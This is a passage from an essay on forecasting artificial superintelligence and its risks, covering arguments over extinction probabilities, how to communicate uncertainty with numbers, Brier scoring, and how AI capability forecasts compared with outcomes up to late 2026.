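1. People will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that they do so within five years.
2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long.
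3. Even if AI advances without sudden jumps, people could credibly lose control of their future little by little.
4. Nobody should neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment, and a 1% chance of developing such a technology within a decade is enough to make the risk credible.
5. So AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions.

Chappell asks anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. He leaves open what the precautions should be. His 1% is the chance of superintelligence, not of extinction. If superintelligence had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%, or 8 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people.

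An AI researcher in the comments argued that any given decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, and that progress in LLMs doesn't change that, because they lack abilities such as noticing what they can't do and then learning it. The researcher added that people were similarly excited in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and that the first general-purpose electronic computer took another hundred years. Chappell answered that a decade of startling progress, in which serious experts expect more progress, is much more likely than an average decade to produce superintelligence. Babbage's contemporaries could have allowed for rapid progress while being 99% sure of hitting an obstacle. That seems right, since someone who gives many such things a 1% chance each should expect almost none of them to happen.

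The same critic argued that AI safety would be a poor use of charitable money even at a 1% probability, because companies and governments already work on it and nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. This argument bears on where additional donations should go, but it doesn't show that society as a whole should do nothing.

Another commenter put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, and accepted some research and precautions but not urgent ones. An estimate this low requires great confidence in the reasoning behind it. If the reasoning has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the mixture formula gives an overall risk of about one in 100,000, a hundred times higher than the commenter's estimate.

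A third critic objected to relying on what serious people believe. Hinduism, the critic argued, has 1.2 billion followers, including many more professors than the number who expect AGI soon, and a great deal depends on whether it is true. Yet the critic didn't think this obliges everyone to give it more than a 1% chance. Another commenter answered that building AGI soon would break no known law of physics, and that some of the world's largest companies are trying to do it. That is a fair distinction, but the critic is right that high stakes and many believers aren't enough to establish a risk.

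They aren't enough to justify any precaution whatever, either. Counting costs and benefits in the usual way, a precaution is worth taking if

$p \times r \times L > C$

where $p$ is the probability of the disaster, $r$ the share of that risk that the precaution removes, $L$ the loss and $C$ the cost. Anyone who treats $L$ as infinite will find that every precaution with some chance of working is worth any finite cost, however small $p$ is. This is the reverse of the safe uncertainty fallacy, since it makes any doubt about safety a reason to pay anything. It also gives no guidance when both options could end in disaster. A ban on advanced AI might prevent one catastrophe and also prevent the AI that would have stopped a pandemic.

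### Narayanan and Kapoor on risk probabilities

The inequality needs a value for $p$, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can supply one that governments should act on. They first made this case, which includes their example of an 80% forecast of an alien landing, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

They see only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past is much like extinction by AI. A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids because they know how much rarer impacts become as asteroids get larger, and can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. AI has no comparable theory. The third way is personal judgment, and judgments of AI risk differ enormously.

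In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a good track record doesn't settle whom to trust, because a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers without anyone noticing. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, another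 standard scoring rule. Unsure forecasters also have a reason to round up under the logarithmic score, since anyone who gives an event a 0% chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens.

Those numbers are huge partly because few of the imagined events are rare. A test on rare events alone would be quicker. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 independent events a 1% chance, about ten should happen. If none do, the forecaster has almost certainly been exaggerating the chances. But skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI, so the larger point still holds.

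The disagreement may not make the estimates useless. A hypothetical programme costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. The table includes only the 8 billion people alive now and does not distinguish a risk by 2100 from a risk over ten years.

| Extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (median AI expert) | 24 million | About $400 |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 3 million | About $3,300 |
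| 1 in 10 million (Chappell's critic) | 80 | $125 million |

The programme is very good value on either of the first two estimates, although they differ eightfold, and poor value on the third. But the "tenth" is invented, and nobody has measured how much any real policy would reduce the risk. One reader of the essay made the related point that a policymaker needs to know what a policy would change, which a probability of doom alone doesn't show.

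Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that would help even if the existential risk from AI were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had promised to defend their claim about restrictions in a later essay. In this one, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That principle may be sound for a democracy, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

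### Planning without a date

Some organisations treat uncertainty about when highly capable AI will arrive as a reason to prepare for several dates. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind think many dates are plausible, including dates before 2030, and they call this the "uncertain timelines assumption". One of their reasons is that experts have a poor record of predicting technology. The physicist Ernest Rutherford was far too cautious when he dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction, while Herbert Simon was far too bold in 1960 when he expected machines to do any human work within twenty years.

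Shah and colleagues conclude from this that a developer needs an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures it can quickly add to its existing ways of training and running models. If progress stalls, much of this work will lose its value, but there will also be less need for it, so they say the plan would "fail relatively gracefully". It would do worse if a new paradigm replaced current methods, since they would have to rethink much of it. The plan also leaves out basic research that might take many years to produce results, which could prove a serious omission if AGI takes until 2045 and their company has done little of that research elsewhere.

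They do sometimes use uncertainty as a reason to wait. They postpone work on risks from abilities that aren't yet in sight, because protections are easier to design once people know how an ability will arise. Waiting is reasonable only if the warning comes early enough, so they also assume that AI won't make large sudden jumps without a jump in computing power or research effort.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the forecasts for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They consider the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. Expertise and ways of testing AI would still be useful even if AGI took until 2050. But rules written too early can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage research, and nobody can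 count the inventions that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument, pushed far enough, could justify almost any spending on precautions.

They recommend starting with measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, and saying openly which other measures depend on when it arrives. Different policies should also wait for different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, even before it is on sale, while help for displaced workers can wait for job losses, provided governments have already built the means to deliver it. Military planners already work this way when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is.

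The table uses invented costs to show why people with very different forecasts might choose the same policy. The last two columns use a forecaster's estimate of 70% and a critic's estimate of 20% for the chance that transformative AI will arrive early unless someone stops it.

| Policy | Cost if AI would arrive early | Cost if it would arrive late | Expected cost at 70% | Expected cost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
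| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| Prepare | 45 | 5 | 33 | 13 |
| Halt development | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Preparing is the policy with the lowest expected loss for both of them, and for anyone whose probability is between about 8% and 88%. A critic who wants to do nothing has to argue that the chance is below about 8%, and saying "it might not happen" doesn't show that.

This agreement depends on the preparations being ready in time. Sarma and colleagues note that many of the measures they recommend might come too late if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect. If preparing achieved nothing when AI arrived early, its cost in that column would rise from 45 to 105. The forecaster would then want a halt and the critic would want to do nothing, so they would have to settle their disagreement about the date after all.

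## Whether admitting uncertainty is the honest position

A critic can also refuse to discuss the date, on the ground that nobody knows it and that giving a number would be pretending. The argument is:

1. Honesty forbids people to claim more confidence than they have grounds for.
2. Nobody has grounds for a confident forecast of transformative AI.
3. So the honest answer to "When will it arrive?" is "Nobody knows."

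Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Premise 2 is true if a "confident forecast" means one that treats arrival by a particular date as nearly certain. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a forecaster can admit uncertainty by spreading probability over many dates. Someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance by 2030, 35% by 2040 and 60% by 2070 isn't confident of any date. Their forecast still implies that a plan which works only if transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2040 has about a one in three chance of failing. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast likewise combined a probability with an admission of great uncertainty.

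To reach the conclusion, the critic needs the stronger premise that nobody has grounds for any probability, even a rough one. I doubt that many critics believe this. A critic might say, for example, that an Automated Coder by early 2029 is more likely than rolling a double six, which has a chance of about 3%, but no more likely than a coin landing heads. That gives a range from about 3% to 50%. The forecaster's 70% is outside that range, so the two disagree about the probability.

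Premise 1 also covers only half of honesty, the half about not claiming too much. A doctor who is 80% sure that a lump is harmless might tell the patient only that nobody can know without a biopsy. The doctor hasn't claimed too much, but the patient will probably leave more frightened than the doctor thinks the evidence justifies.

### When "nobody knows" hides an opinion

People who say "nobody knows" sometimes have a fairly definite view, which their plans can reveal. With the invented costs used earlier for three AI policies, doing nothing was best only for someone who put the chance of early arrival below about 8%. A minister who accepts those costs, says "nobody knows" and does nothing is acting as if the chance were that low. But the minister may think the chance is higher and lack the votes to act. Plans also reveal a probability only when early arrival would clearly make them bad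 plans. A student who starts a six-year medical degree, for example, may expect AI to transform medicine and still think the degree worth having.

Another clue is doubt that applies to only one side's forecasts. A critic may say that nobody can predict what AI will do by 2035, then rely on a projection that the economy will grow by 2% a year until then, which assumes that AI won't transform it. Forecasters of transformative AI do the same if they dismiss a predicted chip shortage because nobody can foresee the chip market, then count on that market to supply ten times more computing power.

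Vague language makes it easier to hide an opinion. Dhami and Mandel report in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that people prefer to give probabilities in words, and that words let them express uncertainty while saving face.

But it would be unfair to suspect everyone who says that nobody knows. In *Experts, Uncertainty, and Decision-Making*, Backus and Little model experts who care about their reputations and find that even good ones are reluctant to admit ignorance. An expert who says "I don't know" may therefore be risking their reputation, and some questions really are unanswerable. Backus and Little suggest checking whether the expert has noticed things about the question that only a good expert would. A critic of AI forecasts could pass this check by explaining why the date is unknowable, for instance because nobody has established what time horizon would be enough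 to replace a company's programmers.

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst who had helped to write it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

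Kent and a colleague drew up a chart to fix the meanings of such phrases. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "probably not" about 30%, give or take 10. Other colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that language could convey only a general sense of likelihood. They also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which let a writer hint at odds he couldn't defend openly. Kent called this fudging, but he failed to get the chart adopted. The CIA's David Wark surveyed readers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found that they broadly agreed on what "probable" and its equivalents meant but disagreed about much else.

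Kent accepted hedged statements when the evidence couldn't support any odds. He thought an analyst should then say only that an event was possible, or that it "might" or "could" happen, so that the reader could make contingency plans. He wanted analysts to save such statements for important matters, because readers who see too many trivial possibilities stop paying attention. Wherever the evidence allowed odds, he wanted analysts to give them. It is possible that a three-legged horse will win a race, but the odds against it are clearly overwhelming. A critic of AI forecasts has years of measurements to work from, so Kent would probably have expected at least rough odds.

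Vague words can seriously mislead readers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in a report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

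Readers can interpret phrases differently even when the phrases seem equivalent. In an experiment in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, people looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose an outcome that fitted a phrase. Most chose a rise outside the range of the climate models' projections for "unlikely", but they didn't often do so for "a small probability". A critic who calls transformative AI by 2029 unlikely may therefore seem to mean that it is outside the range of every serious model, even if they would give it a 20% chance.

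The critic could make a hedge clearer by adding a number, as in "unlikely (about 20%)". In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people and found that they matched the intended meanings better when they saw numbers, alone or beside the words, than when they saw words alone.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Numbers also make it possible to check whether people are as sure as they should be. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance do happen. One forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time.

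Calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't told anyone which events were more likely. A second forecaster gave an 80% chance to half of the events, of which 40 happened, and a 20% chance to the other half, of which 10 happened. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and much more informative.

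The Brier score measures both qualities together. For a single yes-or-no event it is

$(p - o)^2$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.64 and 0.25. Over the 100 events above, the person who always said 50% averages 0.25, and the more informative one averages 0.16.

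"Might" has to be turned into a number before it can be scored. Kent's most doubtful colleague and his most alarmed one had approved the same sentence about an attack on Yugoslavia, though the first put the chance at 20% and the second at 80%. The attack never came, so their Brier scores would have been 0.04 and 0.64.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for saying what they believe. If someone's real credence is $q$ and they state $p$, the score they should expect is

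$q(1 - p)^2 + (1 - q)p^2 = (p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$

A forecaster who believes an event has probability $q$ but states $p$ expects a Brier score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, where lower is better. The last term doesn't depend on what they say, so they do best by setting $p$ equal to $q$. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21. Saying either 90% or 50% raises this to 0.25, so by this standard understating confidence is as bad as overstating it by the same amount.

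The score can still make people who always predict that nothing will happen look better than they are. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay from the forecasting group Samotsvety, describes a hypothetical disaster with a 2% chance each year. A forecaster who says 0% gets a perfect score of 0 in every quiet year, while one who correctly says 2% gets 0.0004. If the disaster comes in the fiftieth year, their totals are 1 and 0.98. The better forecaster is behind for 49 years and finishes only slightly ahead. Someone who has always said that AI won't change much next year may have a good record for the same reason.

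### How much accuracy rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise probabilities contain real information or only make a hunch look exact. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

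The researchers rounded each forecast to match a vaguer way of speaking, then compared Brier scores. For example, analysts often report low, moderate or high confidence, and on that three-level scale any forecast above 67% became 83%. Phrases such as "we judge" convey only that something is more likely than not, so the researchers represented these with two values, 25% and 75%. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

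| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven official phrases of 2015 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Three levels | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Two levels | 31% | 15% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original scores were often close to zero. A correct forecast of 95% scores 0.0025, and rounding it to 75% makes the score 25 times larger.

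Most people's forecasts lose almost no accuracy when expressed in seven phrases with agreed meanings. Vaguer language loses much more, and "it might happen" is vaguer than anything in the table because it covers every probability between zero and one. Rounding all of those probabilities to the midpoint of 50% would give every forecast a score of 0.25, which is worse than the original forecasts' average of 0.153.

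Rounding pulls the most extreme forecasts towards the middle, so it might have helped if people were badly overconfident. It slightly improved the typical extreme forecast when the researchers disregarded the superforecasters' skill, but it reduced accuracy more elsewhere. Practice and an hour of training predicted who benefited from precision, but education and skill with numbers didn't.

The volunteers forecast an average of only 76 days ahead. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the longer and shorter periods in their data, but they had no forecasts spanning several years. Their results are good evidence that ordinary people can usefully distinguish 60% from 80% when predicting world events a few months away, but not that anyone can do this for AI in 2029. Rounding an AI forecast to the nearest ten points, or even twenty, may therefore lose no useful information.

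### The case for refusing to give a number

Many experts avoid numbers because they fear giving a false impression of precision. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from a leading textbook on intelligence work about how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, except in the analyst's conviction. The worry is reasonable. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and someone might also give AGI a 50% chance by 2040. Watching another hundred tosses would hardly change the first figure, but one good paper might move the second to 35%. The number alone doesn't show this difference, so forecasters should also say how easily new evidence would change their estimate.

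Forecasters who leave out the number can still sound too confident. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that readers have taken climate scientists' imprecise forecasts to express more confidence than the scientists intended.

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch have a deeper objection, which applies even to rounded numbers. Popper argued that new knowledge shapes history and that nobody can predict new knowledge by rational methods, because to predict a discovery in detail is already to have made it. Applied to AI, the argument is:

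1. When transformative AI arrives depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.
2. Nobody can know what those ideas are before someone has them.
3. A probability is meaningful only if a good explanation supplies it, as physics does for the decay of an atom.
4. No explanation supplies probabilities for ideas that nobody has had.
5. So "70% by early 2029" describes the forecaster's feelings and gives no information about AI.

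Similar doubts are much older. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who have questioned whether one-off events have probabilities.

The tournament is evidence against the broadest form of this objection. An election happens only once, and we have no theory that gives its probability, as we do for atomic decay. Yet rounding the volunteers' numbers made them less accurate, which shouldn't have happened if they had expressed only feelings. But few of the questions depended on new discoveries, so the results don't refute Popper's point about knowledge.

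Premises 1 and 2 are weaker than they look, though. People can sometimes predict how quickly ideas will come without knowing what they will be, as a patent office does when it plans for next year's applications. And if companies can reach transformative AI mostly by using more computing power with known methods, its arrival depends less on new ideas. Forecasters and critics disagree about whether companies can do this, and it is one of their main disputes.

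A consistent follower of Popper also has to reject "AGI is probably decades away", which is as much a forecast as "70% by early 2029". They can still make decisions, for instance by choosing reversible policies. This position is honest, but it gives no reason to expect slow progress.

*Hurdles of using forecasting* makes a milder version of the complaint. Forecasters who update their probabilities on new evidence will reach the right answer only if they considered it as a possibility, and with AI they may well not have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had studied the dangers of AI for years, didn't foresee the rise of LLMs. The essay still advises people to keep forecasting. Alternatives such as planning around a few scenarios may assume even more about the future, and may make it harder to notice that none of the scenarios fits.

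### Giving an interval

Someone who thinks that 70% is too precise and "nobody knows" too vague can give an imprecise probability, which is a range instead of a single number. Suppose a critic's range for an Automated Coder by early 2029 is 20% to 70%. One interpretation uses a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. The critic would buy the ticket for less than 20p, sell it for more than 70p, and do neither at prices in between.

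New evidence moves both ends of the interval. For example, if the critic learns something that is four times as likely in a world where the Automated Coder arrives by then as in one where it doesn't, Bayes' rule raises 20% to 50% and 70% to about 90%, which makes the interval 10 points narrower.

It also shows that someone who takes "nobody knows" literally can't learn from any evidence short of proof. They start with the widest possible interval, from 0% to 100%, and it never narrows, because any final probability can be reached from some starting point in the interval. They could watch AI replace nine tenths of the world's programmers and still have the same interval for whether it will replace the rest.

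Narrower intervals have costs too:

- They can leave a decision open. With the policy costs used earlier, preparing for AI is best at every probability from 20% to 70%. If the interval runs from 5% to 70%, doing nothing is best at the bottom and preparing is best at the top, so the critic needs some further rule. One such rule is to choose the policy with the lowest expected cost in the worst case, which here means preparing.
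- They are hard to score. If the event happens, the Brier score for 20% to 70% could be anything from 0.09 to 0.64, and a critic could avoid ever being clearly wrong by giving very wide intervals.
- The ends of the interval are precise numbers, and it may be no easier to defend 20% against 19% than it was to defend a single figure.

The philosopher Adam Elga describes another problem with intervals. Suppose you are offered two bets. In one, you lose £10 if an event happens and win £15 if it doesn't. In the other, you win £15 if it happens and lose £10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain £5. But the first bet loses money on average if the probability is 70%, and the second does if it is 20%, so a critic with this interval could reasonably refuse each bet when offered it, and miss the £5. Defenders of intervals can reply that a sensible person would consider the bets together,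 but people sometimes have to make real decisions separately.

For most purposes, I think the best compromise is a single number with a range around it, such as "about 40%, though a month of study might move me to 20% or 60%". Other people can then score the forecast, and they can see from the range that they shouldn't rely on the number too heavily.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

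Some experts sound surer than they are because they fear that people won't trust them if they admit doubt. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether that fear is justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom, 1,484,000. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and the rest also saw a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with no caveat, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Across the four online experiments, the range slightly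 lowered trust in the number and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The sentence lowered trust in the number and, much less, trust in the source. On the BBC website, a range around the unemployment rate caused no detectable loss of trust.

Those were facts about the present, and people might be more forgiving of doubt about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, using a May 2020 study of 2,309 British adults. Some read an estimate of daily COVID-19 deaths over the past week, and others read a projection of 591 a day for the coming week. Giving a range of 371 to 1,081 around the projection didn't lower trust in it. Saying only that the number was uncertain did lower trust in it, for both the past estimate and the projection.

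That bare statement is the closest thing in these experiments to "nobody knows". Readers who lost trust weren't necessarily mistaken, since a number that could be wrong by an unknown amount deserves less reliance. But their reaction means that critics can't defend vagueness by saying it keeps the public's trust, and forecasters can't use the public's dislike of uncertainty as an excuse for hiding it.

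The wider evidence suggests that admitting uncertainty has only a small effect on trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of the studies used fictitious situations, so they may not show how people react to a real expert on a subject they care about. Using numbers instead of words to express uncertainty doesn't always help credibility either. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that forecasters who had given an event a low probability were more credible if they had used numbers when the event happened, but words when it didn't.

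Admitting uncertainty seems to matter most after a mistake. In *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed 1,600 people in Britain a central bank's inflation forecast, then an outcome that differed from it, then a new forecast. Some saw a single line, and others saw a fan chart, which shades the range of likely outcomes around the line. At first, the single line kept people's expectations slightly closer to the forecast. After the forecast proved wrong, expectations moved sharply away from it, but much less among people who had seen the fan chart. In a separate test, half of the members of the public who saw only a line thought it showed little uncertainty, although it gave no information about uncertainty. Readers who took the year in *AI 2027* as a promise made much the same mistake.

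Dries, McDowell and colleagues found similar protection in *When evidence changes*. They gave 800 people a statement from an invented health authority that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, then told them that the evidence had changed. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted at the start that it might be wrong.

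## How cautious and bold forecasts have turned out

By late 2026, enough AI forecasts had come due to compare them with events. Most forecasts of AI's capabilities had been too cautious, including many from people who expected fast progress. The evidence on AI's effects outside tests is less favourable to the bold forecasters, and outsiders can't check some of the evidence behind their latest predictions.

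### The 2022 tournament

The tournament that produced the estimates of extinction risk discussed earlier also asked short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have come due. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields.

The Institute gives results for four of the questions about AI. Three were about how well AI would score on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to each actual outcome.

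| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters much more so than the experts. Multiplying the ratios in the four rows gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally would be 98% sure that the experts understood AI progress better. But that calculation is valid only if the questions are independent, and a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, could have produced all four results. If the four count as one typical question, the ratio is 2.8 and the reader should be 74% sure.

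The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters don't always underestimate new technology. Hydrogen and carbon capture may have lagged because they depend on building expensive industrial plants, and AI would also require a lot of building to transform the economy.

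Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts did about equally well. Individual participants did not beat two rules that need no expertise, assuming that nothing will change and assuming that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This is only limited support for trend extrapolation, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, and both rules do well on those. On the four AI questions in the table, assuming no change would have been very inaccurate.

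### Forecasts made since 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that collect numerical forecasts about AI, and the reasons for them, from experts, superforecasters and the general public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) repeated a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time, so readers can see how the panel's views have changed.

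Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, sits on the panel. In October, he compared some of its forecasts, including his own, with what had happened (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
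| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most of the panel: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly rate of revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

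Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most of the panel's, so most panellists were even further off. He did better on the time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seems on track.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new. He also underestimated how quickly low test scores rise. The same amount of progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% later takes it from 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting about 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. His one forecast that may be too high is a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

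According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted would take six months took between six and eighteen. The error is small for a six-month forecast, but the same proportional delay would turn Hassabis's forecast of two to three years until AGI into between two and nine years.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he scored them over 18 months of unusually fast AI progress. Almost any set of forecasts would look cautious over such a period. Still, several of the gaps are large, and the panel recorded its numbers in advance.

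The largest miss was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, has confirmed the proof.

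A forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens long before its median date. If the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 would give about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, and 4% events do happen. But the result is hard to attribute to luck, because by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Even Todd had given only a 7% chance to a solution by the end of 2027.

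### Cotra's revision and the record of *AI 2027*

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. She put a 20% chance on a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance on one above about 40.

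A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and gave a new guess of over 100 hours. METR has since estimated the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, at about 40 hours. If the horizon doubles once more by the end of December, the year will finish at around 80 hours, far above her first forecast and somewhat below her second. She was right to revise her forecast, but the estimate that prompted the revision was very noisy, and she may have gone slightly too far.

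In the same post she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, people still direct the research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so this almost certainly won't happen. That outcome would barely count against her forecast, though it would be a miss for anyone who had said 90%.

*AI 2027* is the most closely watched bold forecast. Todd, drawing on the AI Futures Project's own August assessment, says that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the world would be two to five months behind the scenario 16 months after its publication in April 2025. But its accuracy varies a lot by measure. It was too cautious about revenue, since its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. It was too bold about time horizons. Naam reads its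 chart as showing that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months, but METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is a week.

One doubt about that chart was specific enough to check. Soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. β-redex replied that the steepest line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025, and couldn't see how any model would reach that in time. Another commenter added that AI scored 75% on a programming test, while the scenario required 85% by the end of the month. β-redex was right to doubt the forecast, as no model reached four hours in 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview did so a few months later. Anyone who took the missed date to mean that growth was about to stop would have been badly wrong.

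Kokotajlo also made an earlier forecast, a 2021 scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams, who is sceptical about superintelligence, thinks it has held up surprisingly well.

### Time horizons inside the companies

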